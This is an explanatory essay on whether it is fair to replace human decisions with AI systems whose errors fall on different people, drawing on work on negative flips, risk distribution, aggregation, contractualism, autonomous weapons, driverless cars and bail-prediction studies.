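# Fairness when AI systems make different mistakes from humans

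## How a machine's mistakes can differ from a person's, and why that bears on fairness

Banks, hospitals, carmakers and armed forces now use software for many decisions that people used to make. In an AI-enabled system, a model makes the decision or strongly shapes it. A model is a program that has extracted patterns from past cases instead of following rules that somebody wrote. The usual argument for such a system is that it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. Even when that is true, its mistakes may affect different people. A borrower whom a loan officer would have judged correctly may lose the loan because of the machine's error, while other borrowers avoid an error that the officer would have made. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such an exchange is fair.

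Suppose that 1,000 people each need a decision and that each case has a right answer. Human deciders get 100 cases wrong, and a machine gets 60 wrong, including 20 that the humans also get wrong. Replacing the humans with the machine therefore reduces the total number of mistakes by 40. It spares 80 people a mistake, but 40 people whose cases the humans would have decided correctly now get a wrong decision.

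The number of newly wronged people depends on how much the machine's mistakes overlap with the humans', which can't be calculated from the two totals alone. If all 60 of the machine's mistakes fell on people whom the humans also got wrong, the change would hurt nobody. If none of them did, 60 people would be newly wronged. The total falls by 40 either way. The only sure way to find the overlap is to give the same cases to both the humans and the machine.

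Computer scientists met the same problem when they replaced one program with another. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips, which is 4% for the 1,000 people above. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

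Yan and colleagues also reduced the number of negative flips. In one experiment, a model retrained in the ordinary way got 30.3% of images wrong, and negative flips made up 6.4% of all images. When training also pulled the new model's outputs towards the old one's, with extra weight on images the old model had got right, negative flips fell to 2.4% and the error rate barely changed (30.5%). So the number of people newly wronged is partly a design choice. It is less clear how far this applies when people made the old decisions, because the method uses the old model's numerical outputs on every training image, and a loan officer records little more than a yes or a no.

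Now add a pattern that the totals hide. Of the 1,000 people, 100 share an unusual trait, and the mistakes fall like this:

| | People | Humans get wrong | Machine gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 100 | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Without the trait | 900 | 90 (10%) | 20 (2.2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) |

For the group of 100, the chance of a mistake rose from 10% to 40%. Someone who saw only the bottom row would miss this, because the rate for all 1,000 people fell from 10% to 6%. Most of the people whom the machine gets wrong but the humans got right are also in this group. The humans made mistakes on only 10 of the 100, so at least 30 of the machine's 40 mistakes there are new.

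### Why machine errors look odd to people

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) write that human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows and increase with tiredness and distraction. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none stays inside the patient. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, seemed to Schneier and Sanders to make mistakes at random across all subjects, with undiminished confidence. A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. If that is right, anyone newly wronged by an AI system has a further disadvantage, because people designed the usual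 checks and appeals to catch human mistakes.

Schneier and Sanders were describing the language models of January 2025, and even then they noted some similarities to people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change the results of an opinion poll. Later evidence confirms part of their account and corrects part of it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 elementary questions to 18 models, and the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The remaining errors clustered, with about 73% of wrong answers coming from misperceiving an image. The study also found that different tasks were hard for people and for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for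 people. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed.

Within a category, errors were again largely random, since failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail close variants of it. These results probably exaggerate the contrast with people, because the question writers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that, on a set of reasoning tasks, language models made the various kinds of error in a human-like pattern.

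*CogBattery* (2026) compares language models with published human results on 13 kinds of psychological task. It found that the confidence models express in words separates their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's confidence does. However, the probabilities models assign internally to their words do this about as well as people's confidence. An operator who can read those probabilities may therefore know when to send a case to a human, even if the person affected by the decision sees only a confident refusal.

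A developer can learn which kinds of cases a system handles badly and can warn or protect people with such cases, but it is much harder to predict which of those people the system will fail.

### Terms for the harm and for those who bear it

A false positive flags someone who lacks the trait the system is meant to detect, as when a fraud detector flags an honest claimant. A false negative misses someone who has the trait, as when a scan reader misses a tumour. The table above combines the two, which is convenient but hides how much their harms can differ, since one error may waste a person's afternoon and the other may lead to a death. Statistical fairness criteria differ mainly in which of these errors they count and how they count them.

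The human baseline is the number, severity and distribution of mistakes made by the people whom a system replaces or assists. For a driverless car, it is the crashes that human drivers would have caused on the same roads. Choosing the wrong baseline can predetermine an argument's conclusion. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) insist on comparing the danger that autonomous weapons pose to civilians with the danger from an all-human force fighting the same war, not with the risks of everyday life.

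Simpson and Müller also separate the level of risk, which is the total harm to expect, from its distribution, which is how the chance of suffering that harm is spread over people. They imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which makes 40 expected deaths. One policy removes the risk for half of them and cuts it to 1 in 1 million for the other half. Another cuts it to 1 in 2 million for everybody. Both policies leave 10 expected deaths but distribute the risk differently. Among the 1,000 people, the machine lowers the level of risk but worsens its distribution, because a 10% risk for everyone becomes 40% for some and about 2% for the rest.

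Many writers care about who bears the extra mistakes. A social group is one that law or society recognises, such as one defined by race, sex, age or disability. A face recognition system that misidentifies Black women more often than white men puts a social group at a disadvantage. Disadvantage by kind is broader. It covers anyone who faces more mistakes because the system handles their kind of case badly, whether or not people with such cases form a social group. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives an example that fits, a self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car may learn local driving customs as if they held everywhere, and people on streets with other customs then bear the extra errors.

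Arbitrary treatment of a group can become a more serious concern if it is widespread. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of left-handed job applicants. If one employer rejects them all, the practice is arbitrary and foolish, but handedness doesn't determine anyone's place in society. If employers, schools and landlords all rejected them, left-handed people would begin to look like a group in need of special concern. Race and gender warrant that concern because they have limited people's chances in many parts of life at once, and race has often done so across generations.

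Some mistakes harm people who were never the subject of a decision. Collateral harm is harm to people who are not its intended object, such as civilians near a military target. The online catalogue *List of Harms* includes the case of an autonomous test vehicle that killed a pedestrian, who had no part in the test, because the system did not recognise someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

Residual bias is the unequal or arbitrary error that remains after reasonable attempts to remove it. A lender has residual bias if it gathers better records and retrains its model but still refuses reliable borrowers from one group more often than those from another.

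### Two kinds of complaint, and two senses of "bias"

One of the 40 newly wronged people is a woman who would have repaid her loan but whom the machine refuses. She might object that the lender treated other reliable borrowers better than her. This complaint is comparative because its force depends on how others fared. She might instead object that she was a good risk and the lender turned her down. This complaint is non-comparative because it would be just as true if she were the only applicant that year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice illustrates the distinction with a pie. To know how big a slice is rightfully John's, one must know who else has a claim to the pie, unless somebody has already promised John the whole pie.

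American constitutional law has a rough counterpart to this distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. The equal protection clause largely covers complaints about how a person fared compared with others, and the due process clause covers complaints about what the person was owed regardless of how others fared. Some scholars use "fairness" only for the comparative kind and call the other kind justice. That disagreement is about terminology, and the refused borrower has both complaints under either usage.

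Resolving one complaint can leave the other in place. Suppose the operator made the machine less accurate for the 900 people without the trait, until it got 40% of them wrong too. The 100 people with the trait would no longer have a comparative complaint, but they would still have their non-comparative one, and 340 more people would now share it.

The refused borrower is newly wronged, so she can say that she would have had the loan under the old arrangement. The 20 people whom both humans and the machine get wrong cannot say this, though they too can say that they deserved better and that others got it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the borrower's comparison gives her a claim on anyone. The same comparison favours the machine for the 80 people whom the change spares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field leaves open how to regard a flawed process that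 still improves on human judgment. It also reports Johnson's argument that neither people nor learning algorithms can escape bias altogether, because both generalise from past cases.

Danks and London define "bias" neutrally, as deviation from a standard, and point out that there are several standards. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the statistical standard of the general population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on how the imbalance arose and on what the right distribution of such jobs would be, which cannot be determined from the percentages alone. A statistical bias may even make a system morally better. The developer of a system for allocating health care, for example, might deliberately introduce one by training the system on data that differ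 from present conditions, so that it does not perpetuate an unjust pattern.

Current usage still mixes these senses. For example, Birhane's *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) includes both "unjust" and "inaccurate" in a single definition. In the case of the 1,000 people, the difference between 40% and 2.2% is clearly a statistical skew. Whether anyone is morally at fault would depend on what the unusual trait is, whether the operator knew or should have known about the pattern, and what fixing it would have required.

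### Four answers

People who accept every figure in the example can still disagree about whether it is fair to replace the humans with the machine. Some think it is fair because total mistakes fall from 100 to 60. Others hold that a new system may not put anyone at greater risk than before, and this one raises the risk from 10% to 40% for the 100 people with the unusual trait. Much of the writing on algorithms requires instead that mistakes fall evenly on social groups, so one must first find out whether that trait marks such a group. A fourth view is that no arbitrary trait may shut a person out of an important opportunity, so it matters whether the same 100 people will face the same machine at every other lender they try.

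## The view that fewer mistakes overall are enough

The simplest defence of the machine in the example is that it gets 60 cases wrong, while the humans got 100 wrong. This defence relies on adding up harms across different people, which philosophers call aggregation. Aggregationists accept that the 40 newly wronged people have lost something, but they point out that 80 others have each gained as much, and that either choice leaves some people with wrong decisions. They think impartiality requires counting mistakes equally, whoever they affect.

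### Weapons, cars and the cost of waiting

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes this argument about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin concedes that no such weapon will behave perfectly, but argues that it only needs to treat civilians better than soldiers do. He gives six reasons to expect that it eventually could. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, and it can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It has no fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers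 could also report their crimes.

Much of Arkin's evidence concerns human soldiers. In a 2006 survey by the Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of American soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. These figures suggest how low the human baseline can be, but they don't show that a machine would do better. The comparison depends on machines being able to tell combatants from civilians, which Arkin lists among the unsolved problems.

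Arkin (2015) therefore recommends a moratorium until researchers know whether machines can do better than humans, followed by a gradual introduction in narrow missions, such as countering snipers, with soldiers still present. Arkin opposes a pre-emptive ban because the technology might save civilians, but would accept a ban if it proved unable to do so. Erich Riesen sets a lower standard in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. Riesen argues that a weapon that only matched human-controlled ones in obeying the laws of war would still be worth having, because it would spare a country's own soldiers death, trauma and guilt.

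Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, apply similar reasoning to roads. They argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, and wrong for people to drive once the cars put others at less risk. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to risk other people's is much weaker. The public tolerates the danger of driving because it seems necessary for getting about, but resents unnecessary danger, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. When a safer driverless car is available, a sober human driver becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot" because they also add unnecessary danger.

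Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, supply steps that Sparrow and Howard leave out. Their main premise is that if two means to an end are equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly, one must not use the means that puts others at significantly higher risk. Even a 5% or 10% greater risk of death or serious injury, across a large population, would count as significant. They argue that a slightly stronger version of this premise best explains why drunk driving is wrong. It follows that driving becomes wrong once driverless cars match ordinary ones in availability, effectiveness and cost and put others at significantly less risk. However, the premise concerns the risk to others as a group, so a car that endangered most pedestrians less but a few of them much more could still satisfy it.

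Sparrow and Howard do see a problem with how risk is distributed among the people inside the cars. A small share of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Someone who judges policies only by their total consequences would introduce it at once. A Kantian, who emphasises what we owe each individual, might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close that gap quickly. Even if engineers don't, they argue, governments making public health decisions should consider the total number of lives at risk, because waiting would endanger many people to avoid endangering a few.

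The people harmed by waiting to use the machine are easy to overlook. For every 1,000 cases that a lender leaves to its loan officers, 80 people suffer a mistake that the machine would have avoided. A reliable borrower whom an officer refuses may blame the officer, but she can't know that the machine would have approved her, so she doesn't complain to the managers who chose not to use it. After a launch, everyone whom the machine refuses knows what to blame. Complaints therefore understate the harm of waiting compared with the harm of launching.

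Sparrow does not extend the argument about cars to weapons. *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow's reply to Arkin, supports prohibiting autonomous weapons, although Sparrow finds the case that they are evil in themselves weaker than critics sometimes claim. One can therefore judge cars by the total number of mistakes and still think that something else matters in war.

### Human judgment as a baseline

Research on judges gives little support for treating human decisions as fair by default and requiring justification only for a machine's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review experiments in which judges showed prejudice against members of other groups and let an arbitrary starting figure pull their judgments towards it. In asylum and immigration cases, outcomes varied extremely between judges even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Fatigue and a defendant's demeanour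 can also sway a decision, though neither is good evidence of what the defendant will do.

The reasons judges give may not be their real ones, and nobody can check reasons that aren't recorded. Judges setting bail said they weighed charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but a 1975 study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule that used only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of the participants. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government digest, notes that it is unclear how consistent decisions are between courtrooms, or even between defendants before the same judge.

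Some of this variation reflects different values rather than error. A strict judge and a lenient one may agree about a defendant's risk but disagree about whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or to release a dangerous one. Rules of thumb can also be surprisingly accurate, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge.

Inconsistency also makes it harder to say who has been newly wronged. If a loan officer's verdict depends partly on the time of day, or on which officer handles the case, a borrower refused by the machine can say only that a human would probably have approved her, since the humans in the example decide 90% of cases correctly. This weakens her complaint a little. But human inconsistency also has an advantage that a count of mistakes doesn't reflect. When errors depend on luck, each person has a fair chance of escaping them, whereas a machine that handles an unusual trait badly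 will keep making mistakes about people who have it.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka sets out a modest form of the argument from human fallibility. It holds that a well-designed and supervised AI system might avoid mistakes and biases at least as well as people do alone, and that if so, people may do one another a disservice by not using it. Susienka replies that human fallibility affects AI systems too, because people choose their training data, labels and cut-offs. A bank may even choose a goal other than accuracy, by setting up its system to turn away every doubtful borrower although this means refusing many good ones.

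Susienka's deeper reservation would apply even if every AI output were correct. Susienka argues that a judge owes a defendant, and a doctor owes a patient, a decision from someone who understands what it means for that person's life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" and concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

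Under this objection, the 40 newly wronged people have no special claim, because all 1,000 people would lose the human decision, including the 80 who avoid a mistake when the machine decides. An aggregationist can also ask how often human deciders give people individual attention now, since a judge who nearly always follows the prosecutor gives the defendant little. Susienka accepts that some people might prefer a machine, for example after a pattern of biased treatment, and that using one may sometimes be the best option available.

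### The bail study

The best-known attempt to measure what society might gain by replacing human judgment is a 2018 study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan. They used records of bail decisions in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The law limited these judges mostly to considering the risk that a defendant would flee, so the researchers had a fairly clear standard for a mistake. They trained a model to predict that risk from the recorded facts of each case, using many small decision trees that each corrected errors left by the earlier ones.

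Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because researchers could see only whether released defendants returned to court, not what jailed defendants would have done if released. It is risky to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same records, because the judges may have seen something in the courtroom that the records omit.

The team's solution relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which meant that strict and lenient judges handled similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the people lenient judges released to estimate how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. They had no such comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for these they ran the simulation under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

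Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in simulations, using the model to choose whom to release could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The study also showed where the judges went wrong. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people who faced a minor charge and treating safe people who faced a serious one as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest defendants. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better at reducing crime than the judges,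 probably because it copied their general policy without their inconsistency.

Later work on the same data narrowed the conclusion. Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occurred was clearly an improvement. Whether letting it decide every case was also better depended on how one weighed unnecessary detention against misconduct.

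### What judges did with the scores

The bail study simulated a machine that replaced the judges. In practice, courts have given judges a score and let them decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that this has had at most modest effects. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases. In some of them, judges received a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on nine factors. The judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time, yet their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those in cases without a score. One reason may be that the tool was less accurate than the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared its recommendations with decisions that judges made alone and found that the tool had more false positives and more errors overall. The bail study used a different model from this simple points system, so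 a gain from one is not evidence of a gain from the other.

Judges also override these tools often, with mixed results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a US city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. Only a small fraction of the judges outperformed the algorithm, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. These judges seem to have used relevant details that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, so the explanation is tentative.

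New York City judges may have made racial disparities worse by overriding the city's pretrial release tool. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) examined how closely judges followed the tool. As the news site Hell Gate reported, judges departed from it more often for Black and Hispanic people. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, they set bail for Black people at a rate 51% higher than for white people. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), judges also seemed to count unstable housing and earlier warrants a second time, after the tool had already included them. The researchers did not watch hearings or question judges, so they did not know judges' case-specific reasons.

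Susienka expects the opposite problem, that people will rarely dare to overrule a machine. The court evidence so far doesn't support this, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Institutional concerns may partly explain why. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a qualitative study of four large American criminal courts, describes judges considering the legitimacy of their decisions when they choose how to use scores.

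An adviser can even have an effect contrary to the one it was designed for. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked people to estimate test-takers' mathematics scores with the help of an average for similar people. When the average ignored gender, it left participants' own misconceptions uncorrected, and they estimated that women did worse than men, although women had done better. When participants received separate averages for men and women, the gap in their estimates disappeared.

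For an aggregationist, the total that matters is therefore the number of mistakes that people and the machine make together under the rules the lender will actually use. If the loan officers in the example could overrule the machine, the number of mistakes might not fall to 60. It might stay near 100, or a few excellent officers might bring it below 60.

### The 40 and the 80

Suppose the machine does decide alone and the total number of mistakes falls to 60. The aggregationist approves, even though most of the new harm falls on people with the unusual trait (at least 30 of the 40 newly wronged) and most of the benefit goes to people without it (at least 70 of the 80 spared).

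Critics object that this ignores the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid greater pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the benefit. In a society, the losses and benefits can fall on different people. When the machine refuses a reliable borrower, she gains nothing from the loans that two others got. Sparrow and Howard cite Rawls and Williams for this criticism of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the greatest total benefit.

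The aggregationist replies that the 80 are separate persons too. Keeping the humans would make each of the 80 bear a mistake for somebody else's sake, and the benefit to the 40 would not compensate them. This reply doesn't require adding up harms. If each of the 40 is paired with one of the 80, the two people in each pair have equally strong claims, since each stands to suffer one mistake. The remaining 40 of the 80 would also gain from the machine, and nobody on the other side has a claim to balance theirs.

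I find no flaw in the pairing as long as one compares outcomes.

The result changes if one instead compares people's chances before anyone applies. The machine raises the risk for each of the 100 people with the trait by 30 percentage points and lowers it for each of the other 900 by just under 8. If one compares a person with the trait to a person without it, the person with the trait has the larger complaint in any such pair. To approve the machine, the aggregationist must now add up many small gains until they outweigh fewer large losses, which is what the critics reject.

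Sparrow and Howard's defence of early driverless cars avoids the hardest version of this problem. In their case, most drivers might face a slightly higher risk, which they would presumably refuse if they knew about it, but better engineering would soon remove the increase. In the example, a few people face a much higher risk, and a better total does not guarantee that their position will improve.

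### Severity and spread

Counting mistakes measures harm only if the mistakes are equally bad. A machine that makes 60 mistakes where humans make 100 still does more harm if its average mistake is more than 1.67 times as harmful as theirs. In bail decisions, the two kinds of error are jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one, and no dataset contains how much worse one is than the other. Whoever sets the score at which a defendant counts as high risk has made that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

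Harm may not grow in proportion to the intensity of pain either. Riesen argues that it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100 units, because pain gets worse faster than its intensity rises. An aggregationist who agrees has a reason to care how mistakes are distributed when the same person suffers several. This reason doesn't apply when each person suffers at most one mistake, as in the example.

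Suppose a developer offers another machine that also makes 60 mistakes, but makes 6 of them among the 100 people with the trait and 54 among the other 900, so that everyone's risk is 6%. If every mistake does the same harm, a pure aggregationist has no reason to prefer this machine to the one that gets 40% of the smaller group wrong. Most people would prefer the new machine, and the aggregationist could agree by using an even spread to break ties. But a tie-breaker applies only when the totals are equal. If the new machine made 61 mistakes, the aggregationist would have to choose the machine that fails 40 of the 100, or else admit that a fairer spread is worth some additional mistakes and say how many.

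## The view that nobody may be put at greater risk than before

One view is that benefits to some people cannot justify putting others in more danger than they already faced. Someone who holds this view does not have to say how many extra mistakes are worth accepting to spread them more fairly. On this view, the machine in the example is unfair to the 100 people with the unusual trait, however many mistakes it prevents.

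The most careful application of this view to machines concerns weapons. Like Arkin, Simpson and Müller defend some autonomous weapons, but they don't rely on the total number of lives saved. They accept just war theory's assumption that saving more lives overall does not excuse wronging an individual, and they try to show that some of these weapons would still be permissible.

### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

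Simpson and Müller respond to an argument Robert Sparrow published in 2007. Sparrow held that nobody could be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. The designers built it to act in ways they can't predict, the commander never ordered the crime, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Somebody must answer for unlawful killings in war, so Sparrow concluded that armies may not use such weapons.

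Simpson and Müller reply with the case of child soldiers. A child may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed the child are. Someone who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home is similarly negligent. Commanders and politicians who entrust killing to an incompetent machine therefore remain responsible for what it does.

However, some deaths may still be nobody's fault. No engineer can build a bridge that nothing could bring down, so somebody has to decide how strong it must be. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. It depends on the bridge's cost and value, how much harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it. The standard might require a bridge to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years and to withstand a magnitude 5 earthquake. If the bridge collapses because somebody drove a 7-ton truck across it, the driver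 is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because building for such rain would have wasted resources that could do more good elsewhere.

For some products, a single failure can't show whether the product is reliable enough. Suppose that no more than 1 in 1,000 patients who take the malaria drug Mefloquine ought to suffer hallucinations. Checking whether the drug meets this standard requires figures for everyone who took it. The company that sells it knows the drug will harm some people, so the company is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it has done nothing blameworthy if the drug is as safe as morality requires. If a machine wrongly refuses a borrower a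 loan, her case alone likewise can't show whether the machine is reliable enough.

A tolerance level can also be strict, which means that every failure is somebody's fault. If morality sets a strict level for autonomous weapons, somebody is to blame for every civilian they kill. Otherwise, an army might permissibly use a robot that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller accept that each of those civilians had a right not to be attacked, but they follow the philosopher Judith Thomson in distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right, but doesn't violate it if diverting the trolley was permissible. Simpson and Müller say that whether a robot's killings could be permissible in this way depends on whether the robot redistributes risk fairly.

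### Four policies for 20 million people

There is a good case for forbidding any increase in anyone's risk. An army that sends robots instead of soldiers protects its own people by exposing the other side's civilians to a new danger. Those civilians haven't agreed to it, seem to gain nothing from it, and could not be compensated for their deaths. Simpson and Müller compare this to a world like that of *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only toads own cars and the other animals always walk. In that world someone, usually a toad, is to blame whenever a car runs over a badger.

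They make the objection precise with a principle from the philosopher James Lenman. In *Contractualism and Risk Imposition*, Lenman (2008) asks how contractualism can allow people to expose one another to the risk of harms they may not inflict directly. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is right if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one. Scanlon imagines a worker, Jones, suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes and annoy millions of viewers, but no viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

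Lenman's Precaution Thesis applies this idea to risk. It requires people who impose risks on others to take all reasonable precautions, in a way they can justify by each individual's own reasons. Lenman describes this as "aiming any precautions we take at the safety of each affected person". The earlier example of 20 million people best illustrates the thesis. Lenman devised policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added G and H, which each leave 10 expected deaths.

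| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

An aggregationist prefers F to E because F saves nine more lives. But F makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, which raises the expected deaths among them from 2 to 10. The only justification one could offer them is that other people benefit, so the Precaution Thesis rules F out.

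Critics of autonomous weapons can say these weapons resemble policy F. Simpson and Müller argue that the weapons could instead resemble G, because civilians in a war zone are already in danger from human soldiers. Suppose a council builds a dam above a valley where floods sometimes drown villagers. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. Similarly, autonomous weapons could remove the risk to one side's soldiers while reducing the risk to the other side's civilians.

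Policy G makes everyone safer, though it benefits some people more than others. Choosing it would be unfair if H were available, since H has the same number of expected deaths and shares the risk equally. But nothing like H is available for the weapons, because robots remove all risk to one side's soldiers and leave some risk to the other side's civilians. Someone who still rejected G would have to hold that nobody may be made safer unless everybody can be. Simpson and Müller point out that this principle would have forbidden rescues like Oskar Schindler's.

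Simpson and Müller end up with two conditions. Let r1 be the risk of unjust death that civilians face from an all-human force, and r2 the risk they face from a force that includes autonomous weapons. The risk r2 must be lower than r1 and as low as is technologically feasible. If engineers can build a weapon that never attacks a civilian, an army must use that one. If they can't, the safest weapon they can build meets the second condition. Simpson and Müller cite experts who disagree about whether r2 would in fact be lower than r1.

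### How finely to sort people

Simpson and Müller write as if all of a country's civilians faced the same r1 and r2, but this may be false when machines make different mistakes from humans. A weapon that recognises pickup trucks with guns mounted on the back might be safer for most civilians than a human patrol, but more dangerous for a farmer who carries a pump on the back of a pickup.

The lender has the same problem. For all 1,000 applicants together, r1 is 10% and r2 is 6%, so the machine meets the condition that r2 be lower than r1. But r2 is higher than r1 for the 100 applicants with the unusual trait, so the machine looks like policy F when applicants are separated by that trait.

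Sorting people into smaller groups can change the verdict again. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people with the trait have long credit histories and 50 have short ones, and that the loan officers made 5 mistakes in each group. The machine might make 4 of its 40 mistakes among those with long histories and 36 among those with short ones. A woman with the trait and a long history then faces an 8% risk, down from 10% with the officers. She seems to have a complaint if one sorts people by the trait alone, but not if one also sorts them by credit history.

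Everybody belongs to many classes at once, each with its own rate of mistakes, and it is often unclear which rate is a given person's risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that because of this problem, theories on which an act's permissibility depends on how large a risk it imposes on an individual often leave it indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Burri concludes that principles about risk should not mention individuals' numerical risks, and should allow for the fact that the available estimates will rarely fit the particular situation.

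In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that experts can be wrong, so most people remain uncertain even when an expert gives them an exact probability. People can't keep every doubt in mind, so they simplify by treating the estimate as the true probability. A borrower who hears that her risk is 6% may be simplifying in this way, since the figure depends on how the lender chose to sort its applicants.

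At the extreme, one could sort people by everything about them, so that each person was in a class of one. If the officers and the machine would each decide a given case the same way every time, everyone's risk would be either 0% or 100%, and the machine would raise it from 0% to 100% for the 40 newly wronged people. Only a machine that made no new mistakes would then be permissible. Even one mistake in 1,000 cases would rule a machine out if the humans would have got that case right. The same reasoning would forbid nearly all new medicines and roads, since they eventually harm somebody who would otherwise have been fine. This is a version of what philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

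Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can avoid aggregation. Fried argues that many of their principles are aggregation by another name, and that the others work only for a few odd cases. These would, in Fried's view, forbid all action if people applied them to the ordinary activities that cause most accidental harm.

Some philosophers hope to avoid paralysis by letting people exchange risks. Simpson and Müller attribute to Altham and Hansson the idea that a risk may be justified if it is reciprocal, as when two drivers endanger each other and both benefit from driving. This could justify the lender's use of its machine only if the people its machine disadvantages gain enough from other people's use of similar machines. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) gives people who stand to lose from an activity more control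 over its terms, so that they can insist on standards that protect them and on a share of the benefits.

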